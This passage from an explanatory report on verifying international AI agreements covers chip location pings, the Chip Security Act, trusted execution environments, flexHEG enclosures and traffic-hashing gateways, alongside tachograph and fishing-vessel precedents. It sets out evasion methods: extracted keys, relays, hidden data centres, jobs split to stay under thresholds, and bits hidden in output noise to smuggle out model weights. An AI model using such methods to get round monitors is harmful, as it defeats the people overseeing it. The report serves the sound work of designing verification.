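Suppose 30 of every 1,000 trucks have a manipulated tachograph, and the reader flags 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. Inspectors would stop 24 manipulated trucks and about 49 others, so about one stop in three would find manipulation. If they stopped 73 trucks at random, they would find about two manipulated ones. At half an hour each, examining 73 trucks would take about 37 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000. Inspectors also need to stop trucks whose tachographs should respond to the reader but don't.

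The European Labour Authority's *Inspection innovations used during road transport inspections* describes inspectors using such readers to choose trucks during joint checks. Bulgaria's inspectors began using them in early 2026, with seven antennas for the whole country, according to the Bulgarian Ministry of Transport and Communications' *Road Transport Administration Begins Remote Tachograph Monitoring Using New Devices* (2026).

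### One root key for rival governments

AETR covers all the EU states and, by the Commission's count in 2011, 22 other countries. The non-EU countries had to require digital tachographs in new vehicles from June 2010. *Implementation of the AETR* (2006), by UNECE, the UN commission that administers the treaty, includes a plan to help them prepare. The treaty is still gaining members, and came into force for Israel in February 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *European Agreement concerning the work of crews of vehicles*.

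The members have struggled to agree on how to update the device. Under the treaty, EU changes to the digital tachograph's specifications bind all members automatically. This avoids delay, but the EU has acknowledged that it caused discontent among countries that had no part in writing the specifications. For the smart tachograph, the EU sought agreement instead. But any one country can block a treaty amendment by objecting within six months, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) noted that the parties had not reached unanimous agreement.

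As a result, some trucks can use older equipment than others on the same roads, depending on their route. TrasportoEuropa's *Smart tachograph 2 is not mandatory for non-EU transport* gives the example of a journey from Poland to Russia through Belarus. A company could abuse this by using the older device on ordinary EU journeys, so the driver of an empty truck must be able to prove that it is returning from an AETR journey or about to start one.

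The root key caused a more serious dispute. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Commission suspended certification for Russia and Belarus, and the two countries then questioned the Commission's role in the treaty. The Commission had been certifying other countries' keys under a temporary arrangement that ran until May 2024. *Council Decision (EU) 2024/2566* (Council of the European Union, 2024) described a new arrangement as highly unlikely, so the service to 14 other countries was at risk. The EU proposed writing the Commission's role into the treaty, but only for countries that the EU had not taken security measures against.

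Belarus and Russia have discussed an alternative. Yury Dubina, a Belarusian transport official, said they would prefer one that is technically equivalent to AETR's system but independent of others, according to Reform.news' *Belarus and Russia Working on an Alternative to the European System*. By contrast, the EU-Ukraine Joint Committee's *Decision No 2/2025 of the Joint Committee* (2025) recognises the Commission as the root authority and gives Ukraine the keys it needs for smart tachographs. Auto24's *Смарт-тахографы стали обязательными* (2026) reports that since July 2026 Ukraine has required the second version of these devices in newly registered trucks on international routes.

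The Commission's decision is understandable, but a treaty between rivals needs to keep working when relations get worse. The divided certificate authority described earlier would be safer than a single root key held by one side, and the parties should agree in advance how devices already in use will keep reporting if that authority breaks down.

### Vehicles and boats without a device

A tachograph can't report on a van that doesn't have one. Until July 2026, the EU's rules for goods transport covered only vehicles above 3.5 tonnes, so a haulier could avoid them by using smaller vans. They now also cover vans above 2.5 tonnes on international journeys. Police in the German state of Hesse soon found three such vans without a tachograph, fined the drivers and stopped the vans from continuing (trans.info, 2026). The missing tachographs were fairly easy to detect because vans use public roads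 and police can look inside.

There is rarely anyone at sea to observe fishing boats, so many governments require larger ones to carry a sealed unit that finds their position by satellite and reports it to the authorities. The EU has applied this to boats of 12 metres or more since 2012, and its rules at the time required a report at least every two hours. A boat at the edge of a closed area could therefore report its position, travel for half an hour at 10 knots, fish five nautical miles inside the area for an hour, and return to the edge in time for its next report. Inspectors also have to infer from a boat's speed whether it is fishing; a trawler, for example, slows down when it tows a net.

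Reports sometimes stop altogether, and the authorities can't easily tell a broken antenna from a skipper who has cut the power. Under the EU's 2011 rules, whatever the cause, the skipper had to report the boat's position by other means every four hours, and once back in port the boat could not normally leave until the tracking unit worked. A treaty on computing could similarly require that, if a cluster's monitoring device stops working, the cluster must stop large jobs until the device works again.

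Many ships also broadcast their position openly to avoid collisions, using a separate system called AIS. Heather Welch and colleagues estimated in 2022 that boats switching off AIS hid up to 6 per cent of fishing vessel activity, but their estimate covers only boats that normally broadcast. Fernando Paolo and colleagues looked for the rest by comparing satellite radar images from 2017 to 2021 with AIS records, and concluded in 2024 that about three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking. Many of these boats were probably breaking no rule, since countries differ in which vessels they require to broadcast, and some were reporting privately to their governments.

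Radar works for this because a metal ship reflects it whether or not the crew cooperates. A monitor of AI agreements would also need evidence that doesn't depend on the host's cooperation, such as satellite images of large buildings or the records of chip manufacturers and electricity companies. The host may be able to influence some of these records, but it would have to do so separately from its attack on the monitoring devices.

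### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected an official test, using clues such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the car was apparently driving. The cars ran the approved program exactly as Volkswagen had installed it, including the hidden function, so remote attestation would have found a matching measurement in every one.

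Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had paid them to test three diesel cars, expecting American models to be cleaner than European ones. The researchers drove the cars around California with portable instruments on board. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagens, both of which had passed in the laboratory, exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit.

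The road tests didn't reveal the cause. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator kept testing. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, more than a year after the researchers published their results, and said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The EU has since added road tests to its approval procedure.

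A program that a host supplies for inspection could detect the inspection in the same way. Both sides should therefore read its source code and also test it at unpredictable times under ordinary conditions. Measuring something the program doesn't control, as the researchers did with the exhaust, is even better.

### Where to sign and what to compare

Signing data inside the sensor protects it from that point on. The tachograph's encrypted pulse count works this way, which makes a hidden switch in the cable much less useful. A test-ban station that signs its data in the digitiser leaves the cable from the sensor exposed. For an AI chip, this is a reason to count operations in the chip itself instead of in a program that reads a log. But a signature can't protect against tampering in front of the sensor, such as placing a magnet there.

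Checking that the device reports on the real activity takes a second source of evidence, which is most useful if the host doesn't control it. For a truck's tachograph, the satellite receiver is a good check on the motion sensor, but both are in the haulier's truck. A ferry ticket or a weighbridge record is cruder evidence, but it comes from another company, which has its own reasons to keep it accurate. Such records also help inspectors find trips for which the driver has shown no tachograph record.

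### Does an imperfect device deter cheating?

A device can be useful even if some people evade it. In 2008, Sally Thornley of Britain's Freight Transport Association told Commercial Motor that determined fraudsters could nearly always get around a high-tech system, but that digital tachographs would make fraud much harder. According to the Commission, inspectors broadly agreed that digital tachographs were a great improvement.

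There is little evidence that newer tachographs reduce cheating. The Commission had no reliable figures from before 2006 to compare with later ones, and Sherrington (2010), in *Fiddler on the hoof*, thought digital tachographs appeared as prone to fiddling as the old ones. Newer equipment can even make the problem worse for a while. Anderson reported that convictions for tampering with the signal or power supply rose tenfold when electronic tachographs replaced mechanical ones, because it is easier to interrupt a wire than to jam a rotating cable.

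Some evidence suggests that enforcement matters. Anderson noted that Britain, which enforced the rules strictly, had proportionally fewer fatal accidents involving heavy vehicles than any other EU country, even though its drivers worked longer weeks on average. Countries differ in many other ways, such as road quality, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to tachographs.

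Penalties also affect how much a better device can deter cheating. In 2011 the fines for the most serious offences ranged from about €58 in Malta to €5,000 or more in countries such as Germany and Austria. If inspectors have a 1 per cent chance of catching a cheat on any given day, the expected fine is at least €50 a day in Germany but only about 58 cents in Malta. A device that doubles the chance of detection doubles both amounts, but a haulier in Malta could still easily treat the fine as a running cost.

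## Verifying where AI chips are

A smart tachograph finds its position by satellite. AI chips are used indoors, where satellite signals are weak and the chips' owners can easily fake them, so the leading proposal for locating chips is ping-based location verification. A trusted server sends the chip a message, times the signed reply and calculates the chip's maximum possible distance from the server.

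Interest in the method comes mainly from efforts to stop smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a common route, in which a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. In treaty terms, the buyer is the host and the US government is the monitor.

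### Timing the reply

A ping uses a private key inside the chip, like the one that signs a GPU's attestation reports:

1. The server sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which tells it which chip replied.
4. It converts the time into a maximum distance.
5. It repeats the test and keeps the fastest reply, because a delay can only make the result less precise.

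Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and nothing travels faster. The signal has to go out and come back, so

maximum distance in km = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

Suppose a buyer says that a chip is in Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets the chip's signed reply after 8 milliseconds. The chip is at most 1,200 km from Singapore. It can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away at its nearest point, but it could be in Malaysia, Indonesia or southern Vietnam.

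A second server narrows down the chip's location. If a server in Jakarta gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km of Jakarta. All of Malaysia is farther away than that, so the buyer's statement is false even though the chip has not gone to China.

The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is about 130 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in less than 0.9 milliseconds to rule China out. The response time also includes the time the chip takes to sign its reply. If signing takes 3 of the 8 milliseconds in the Singapore example, the chip is within 750 km. But the monitor can't subtract those 3 milliseconds unless it is sure the host can't make the chip sign faster.

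The chip is probably much closer than the limit, because light in ordinary optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its full speed and cables rarely run straight. The monitor could get a more precise estimate by assuming a typical network speed, but *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns that a host could defeat such an estimate with dark fibre, a private cable that avoids the delays of the public network. Suppose each millisecond of reply time in the region normally corresponds to 50 km of distance. The monitor would estimate that the chip in the example is 400 km away, but with a direct cable it could be almost 800 km away, which is still within the 1,200 km limit.

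### Delays, stolen keys and silence

The host controls the chip's network connection and can delay the reply by any amount. It can't make the reply arrive sooner than light could make the round trip, because the chip can't sign a nonce before receiving it. A chip in China therefore can't appear to be in Malaysia, but if a chip in Malaysia has a slow connection, the monitor might be unable to rule out that it is in China. A slow reply doesn't prove where the chip is and only gives the monitor a reason to look further.

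Timing also limits the relay attack described earlier. If a computer in Malaysia forwards the nonce to a chip in China, the extra distance makes the response measurably slower. Over short distances the delay is too small to detect, so a chip in one building could still appear to be in another across town.

IAPS also suggests watching for changes in reply times. If a chip's fastest reply goes from 8 to 30 milliseconds and stays there, someone may have moved the chip, or the network company may have changed the route. Comparing it with neighbouring chips would often show which happened, because a new route should slow every chip in the building, while a theft would affect only the stolen chips.

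All this fails if someone extracts the chip's private key. The host could put the key in an ordinary computer near the server and have it answer every ping while the chip ran in China. The memory attacks of 2025 took keys from main processors, not GPUs, so a system that uses the GPU's own key would avoid those attacks. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying a GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests. It would need to work just as well on thousands of chips of the same model, and against a host that tries to imitate a particular chip.

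A chip that is disconnected from the internet can't reply to a location ping, and some data centres keep their chips offline for good security reasons. If the monitor ignores missing replies, a smuggler can hide a chip by disconnecting it, without having to extract its key. The monitor therefore needs a list of every chip and a limit on how long a chip can go without replying before someone must show it to an inspector.

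### How pings compare with the alternatives

In October 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a comparison of ways to locate exported chips, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they had considered five groups of methods:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the chips;
- mail-in inspections;
- video inspections;
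- inventory management tools;
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, methods based on the networks around the chip, and pings.

They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

The figures from IAPS show why the most precise kinds of geolocation did badly:

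| Method | How it locates the chip | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | The chip reports a position it works out from satellite signals | 3 to 100 metres | Someone can fake the signals for about $200 |
| Surrounding networks | The chip reports nearby phone masts, Wi-Fi routers or internet addresses | 50 to 500 metres | It relies on insecure public systems |
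| Pings | Servers in known places time the chip's reply | 10 to 1,000 km | It needs many well-placed servers |

The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating for each what the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would find. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. However, the scenarios all come from the same model and would share any mistake in it.

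Feldgoise still thought pings had serious limitations and that inspections were a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. He expected location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but said nobody could know how much smuggling they would deter. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET as saying that pings are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, equivalent to a timing error of about 0.2 milliseconds. At that accuracy, the monitor can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. Pings also can't show who is using a chip.

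Earlier work by IAPS estimated that a ping system built entirely in software would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, if it only had to check that chips are not in a forbidden country. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 servers near the world's major data centres at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher figure is small compared with the value of the smuggling the servers are meant to stop. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a single scheme that took more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. At that price, $12.5 million would buy about 333 chips.

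### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some kind of location check for advanced American AI chips sent abroad. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. Members of both parties sponsored a version in the House of Representatives, which a House committee passed in March 2026.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act now want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of that bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions. In November senators were still considering adding three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according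 to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As of 5 December the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the House committee's version of the bill, which would give the Commerce Department one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that goes to a foreign country or changes hands there. The original bill allowed 180 days. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site, so pings are only one option.

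Supporters and critics disagree about who chooses the method under the bill. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* describes the bill as letting companies decide, though the Commerce Department can add requirements, while Rehman reads the committee's text as leaving the choice to the department. Who chooses matters because some methods are much weaker than others. Rehman points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, and a buyer who knows the date can move the evidence beforehand.

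The bill also addresses kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaign page supporting the bill, says that the bill explicitly forbids back doors, kill switches and spyware. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That would stop the Commerce Department from using this law to demand a kill switch, but it wouldn't stop a manufacturer from adding one or Congress from requiring one later.

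### What the industry says it can do

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including NVIDIA, has opposed the bill from early on. In a July 2025 letter, it and other industry groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full feasibility study first. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

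NVIDIA reportedly gave a different answer in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports the interview and adds that the company never put this in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm it. Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is practical, so his account alone would be weak evidence.

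Other evidence supports him, though. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on NVIDIA's H100 chips, using Google cloud servers. It also cites James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who found in NVIDIA's documents that the processors already contain the necessary key. If so, companies would not have to wait the two or three years a major chip redesign usually takes. IAPS thought six months might be enough.

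NVIDIA also has its own location software, Fleet Intelligence. When the company announced the tool in December 2025, it would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Customers use the software to show the identity and location of their GPUs, and the records feed into audits by the Commerce Department. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes it as combining data from the servers with communication delays, which suggests it includes a form of ping.

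On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced a wider programme to comply with export controls. The programme requires companies outside the United States that rent out NVIDIA's GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on sales to data centres abroad, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. At the time of NVIDIA's announcement, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to face questions in Congress about advanced chips reaching China.

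The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, or roughly 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA gave no start date, no list of covered models and no penalty for companies that refuse. The signed reports work only on Blackwell and newer GPUs, not on the older H100, which vendors in Shenzhen have openly sold.

A smuggler is unlikely to install tracking software willingly. But NVIDIA knows how many GPUs it sold, so if a customer bought 1,000 and the software finds only 600, the customer has 400 to account for. This check depends on accurate sales records at least as much as on timing.

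### Back doors and kill switches

Chinese authorities questioned NVIDIA in 2025 about suspected back doors in its chips. The company replied publicly that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and that adding them would be a bad idea. Transformer links the Chinese concerns to the tracking proposals, but points out that neither pings nor the Chip Security Act requires back doors or kill switches.

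A buyer could accept all of that and still have good reasons to refuse a tracked chip. The ping software would probably arrive in an update from NVIDIA, which has to obey the American government. Without the source code, the buyer can't tell whether the next update will also copy data or slow the chip down. The other side owns the servers that receive the replies, and over time it could use their records to work out roughly where a country keeps its computing power, which could be useful in a war. The buyer's government can't ping chips in American data centers to get the same information in return.

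American promises of limited tracking may also be hard to believe. Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). China's government has condemned the plan to put the chip measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Other customers may dislike the tracking too. CSIS, a Washington think tank, asks in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* whether such controls would preserve global trust in American technology, and Transformer raises the possibility that they will help Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

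Supporters reply that a ping reveals very little. IAPS describes pings as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about roughly where their chips are. A position accurate to 32 km would not help much in choosing a target, and satellites can photograph large data centres anyway. Anyone who uses NVIDIA's chips runs the risk of malicious updates with or without pings. Supporters also argue that a government that can check where chips go can let more countries buy them with less risk.

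These replies deal well with the ping itself but less well with what might follow it. IAPS also discusses "region locking", which would disable a chip, or slow its data exchange with other chips, if nobody could verify its location. The system would then work as a kill switch, and the supplier's government would decide which locations were acceptable. A buyer could reasonably worry about this. To reassure buyers, an agreement would need to rule out remote disabling and let them inspect every update before installing it.

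### When two states check each other

Many of the objections are to a supplier tracking its customers. Under a treaty, each state would consent to verification by the other, and the two could agree on the software. Chips in the United States would also have to answer pings, as would Chinese chips in China, which NVIDIA's software doesn't cover. Each device could carry certificates from both sides, as suggested earlier.

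A treaty would also change the technical problem. An export official needs to confirm that a chip is not in China, and a server in Singapore can often do that from more than a thousand kilometres away. A treaty monitor needs to confirm that a chip is in a particular building in China, which requires a nearby server on the host's territory. If the host could secretly move that server close to chips elsewhere, those chips would appear to be near the server's declared location, so the server would need seals and tamper sensors like any other treaty device. The monitor could also keep servers in its embassy and consulates, which it controls, but a 3-millisecond reply to an embassy in Beijing would only place a chip within 450 km.

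CSET's result on cost may not apply to a treaty either. Exported chips are expensive to visit because they are scattered among many buyers in many countries, whereas a treaty would probably concentrate on a few large, declared data centres. Inspectors there could check a random sample, as with the copies of a device described earlier. If 100 of 10,000 chips were missing, checking 300 would very probably reveal that some were gone, and would take 25 hours at five minutes per chip. Pings would be most useful between visits, as an early warning that declared chips had left the region or stopped replying.

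Neither method finds undeclared chips. Pings could help track chips that the manufacturer registers before their first sale, but the monitor would need factory and sales records to know that the register was complete.

A chip's location also doesn't show who controls it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A Chinese company could rent that GPU over the internet, and every ping would still correctly show the chip in Singapore.

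## Verifying what AI chips are used for

A monitor that has located every chip in a data centre doesn't know whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. Suppose an agreement requires states to give notice before anyone on their territory trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, the level at which two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared start to regulate training. To check compliance, the monitor needs to know which chips exist, what each one computed, and whether this information is complete.

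Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four claims that a monitor has to check:

- the computing that the host declared took place as described;
- it complied with the rules;
- the known data centres did nothing else;
- the host has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A host that wants to cheat will target the weakest check, so doing three checks very well is little use if the fourth is poor.

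Checking the third claim requires what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, in which the monitor adds up the work it has verified and compares the total with what the chips could have done. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, can carry out about 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. A run of 10²⁵ operations uses only 0.3 per cent of that capacity. If the host accounts convincingly for 99 per cent of the capacity, the remaining 1 per cent is enough for three secret runs of that size.

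Chips also rarely work at full speed, and the host can exaggerate how inefficient its programs are. If it says they can use only 30 per cent of the chips' capacity when they actually use 35 per cent, the declared work finishes early, leaving enough time for about 16 secret runs. Baker and colleagues describe estimating how efficiently a given program should run as an open research problem.

The agreement also has to define when several jobs count as one training run. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation that the training of the language model BLOOM could in theory have been disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each.

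### Chips outside the account

The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could account for all but around a million of the rest. A chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. The large data centres that Epoch AI has identified hold only 15 per cent of the chips.

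Small sites are hard to find from outside. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of sites of different sizes with the time each would need to reach 10²⁵ operations, assuming chips similar to NVIDIA's H100:

| Chips | Power | What an outsider might notice | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building | 12 days |
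| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 116 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 3.2 years |

In a test, one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Deliberately hidden sites can be even harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't think a monitor could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. For a limit of 10²⁵ operations, sites with about 1,000 chips are especially worrying, because they are inconspicuous but can still exceed the limit in four months.

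Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Tracking should work well for new chips, but it doesn't help with chips that a host put aside before the agreement began. To find those, inspectors would need old sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers.

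### Relying on the chips' own attestation

The quickest way to find out what the declared chips computed is to use the TEEs they already contain. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a method that two companies were developing. The processor and GPU sign a record of the software they start with, along with a temporary key. That key signs all the code and data they load later. An auditor with the complete logs can check whether the training went as the developer claims.

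The auditor can also repeat part of the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a commercial system in which the company doing the training divides it into blocks and records hashes of the values at the boundaries. The customer picks some blocks, reruns them inside a TEE and compares the results. The results only have to match approximately, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. Each block can run separately, so a customer with more TEEs can check more blocks at once.

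Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the cheap attacks on memory described earlier show that they can't rely on the TEE alone if the host has unsupervised physical access to the machine. The host can also run other software without attesting to it, so the monitor would have to treat every hour without an attestation from a chip as unexplained, even if the host says the chip was off.

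The closest precedent is the digital tachograph. Like an AI chip, it is mass-produced and held by the host, and its certificates chain back to a root key that one side controls. Petrie and Aarne think trusted execution environments (TEEs) could be good enough for domestic regulation. They think TEEs could also serve under a treaty while engineers develop something more trustworthy, if the monitor adds tamper evidence, independent sensors and intelligence.

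### A second processor inside a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which adds a small "guarantee processor" that both sides can inspect. All data going into or out of the AI chip passes through this processor, and a sealed enclosure surrounds both the chip and the processor. If sensors detect someone breaking in, the device erases its keys and can permanently disable the chip.

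Petrie and Aarne explain how such processors could count the operations behind a model that thousands of chips trained together:

1. The host switches all the chips off and on again to clear their memory. Each guarantee processor starts a new session with its count at zero.
2. It counts the operations that its own chip performs.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a log of every session that could have contributed to the data, with the latest count for each.
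4. The receiving processor adds any new sessions to its own log. For sessions already there, it keeps the higher count.
5. The total for the finished model is the sum of all the counts in its log.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add this to its own 2,000, giving 5,000 and counting A's operations twice. The log lists each chip's operations separately, 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips already exchange.

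A developer could try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back disguised as training data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor hashes all incoming data, and the developer must wait before using it unless an auditor confirms where it came from. With a three-month wait, a developer who split a run of almost 10²⁶ operations into ten pieces, each just under the limit, would wait more than two years in total.

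The guarantee processor can check the AI chip by repeating a random part of its calculations, so both sides have to trust the guarantee processor but not what the AI chip reports. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the processor's design and letting each side take apart randomly chosen units. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and accept a result only if at least two of them produce it. Simmons's idea of separate signing units is similar, but it required all the parties to sign.

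The enclosure is a larger version of the hardware security modules that banks use. In April 2025, when Petrie and Aarne wrote their report, only four products on sale had the highest FIPS 140 rating. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne thought states could probably break even the best enclosures. An AI chip is also harder to enclose than a bank's module. It can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in.

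Repairs are another problem. While training Llama 3, Meta had about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would have about one failure a month, and every repair would require opening the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so the rack can keep working after a few failures. Separate enclosures for each chip would also help but would take longer to develop.

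David Dalrymple, who had the original idea for flexHEG, wanted chips to enforce agreed rules themselves without reporting to anyone. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip can't detect whether someone searching for a software flaw means to repair or exploit it. Nobody could justify relying on a new device without occasional inspections, and inspectors need a list of where the chips are. An agreement that only requires notice can leave out automatic enforcement, which avoids most objections to kill switches.

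### Recording traffic and repeating the work

Monitoring equipment can also sit outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Naci Cankaya and colleagues, proposes a gateway on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world:

1. The gateway overwrites parts of each message that could carry hidden information. Where it needs random numbers, both sides generate them together, so neither can choose the result.
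2. It holds the messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because a host could otherwise signal by varying the gaps between them.
3. It hashes the contents and sends the monitor only the hashes. An optical splitter gives the host a copy of the light on this cable, so the host can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
4. The host stores the original data.
5. The monitor later chooses some of the hashes. The host sends the matching data to a separate, secure cluster, which repeats the computation and reports whether the results agree.

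To generate a random number together, each side chooses a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. They then combine the two numbers with the ⊕ operation described earlier. For example, if the host chose 1011 and the monitor chose 0110, the result is 1101. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random. This defends against the kind of hidden message that Simmons found in signatures.

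The monitor needs to repeat only a small part of the work. If a fraction *f* of the host's records are false and the monitor checks *n* at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With 3,200 checks, a verifier has a 96 per cent chance of catching a host that falsified 0.1 per cent of its records, however many records there are.

The main weakness is that repeated AI computations don't always give exactly the same answer, so the monitor has to tolerate small differences, and a host can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a host could hide 0.1 bits in each token, the short piece of text that a language model produces at each step. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens per second, the host could smuggle out 40 megabits per second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that always rounds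 in the same way would reduce the problem, and some developers already use it.

A more basic difficulty for the sample agreement is that the gateway records only what enters and leaves the building, while the training that would violate the agreement happens inside. A host could secretly train a model and then use it in the same data centre. Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe further taps on the network between the chips, which would be much more useful for this agreement.

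The closest precedent is the factory gate at Votkinsk, where the United States measured what left the factory but did not watch production. Here too, someone has to make sure there is no other way out. Neither side has to trust the other's processors in the gateway, but both have to trust the cluster that repeats the work. Scher and Thiergart call such jointly trusted computing "a tall order". Building one small cluster under joint guard should still be easier than securing every AI chip in both countries.

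| Design | What both sides have to trust | Readiness | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEEs already in chips | The manufacturer and its keys | On sale, but not secure enough against a host state | Digital tachograph |
| FlexHEG | The guarantee processor, its factory and the enclosure | Designs and partial prototypes | Banks' hardware security modules |
| Traffic gateway and recomputation | The secure cluster and the guards around the data centre | Design and software simulation | Factory gate at Votkinsk |

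Scher and Thiergart also suggest a simpler measure that would limit training without recording it. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group but only slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange during ordinary training. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the host's code. Ansari is more doubtful because newer training methods need much less communication, and in one project the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

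### Six layers of evidence

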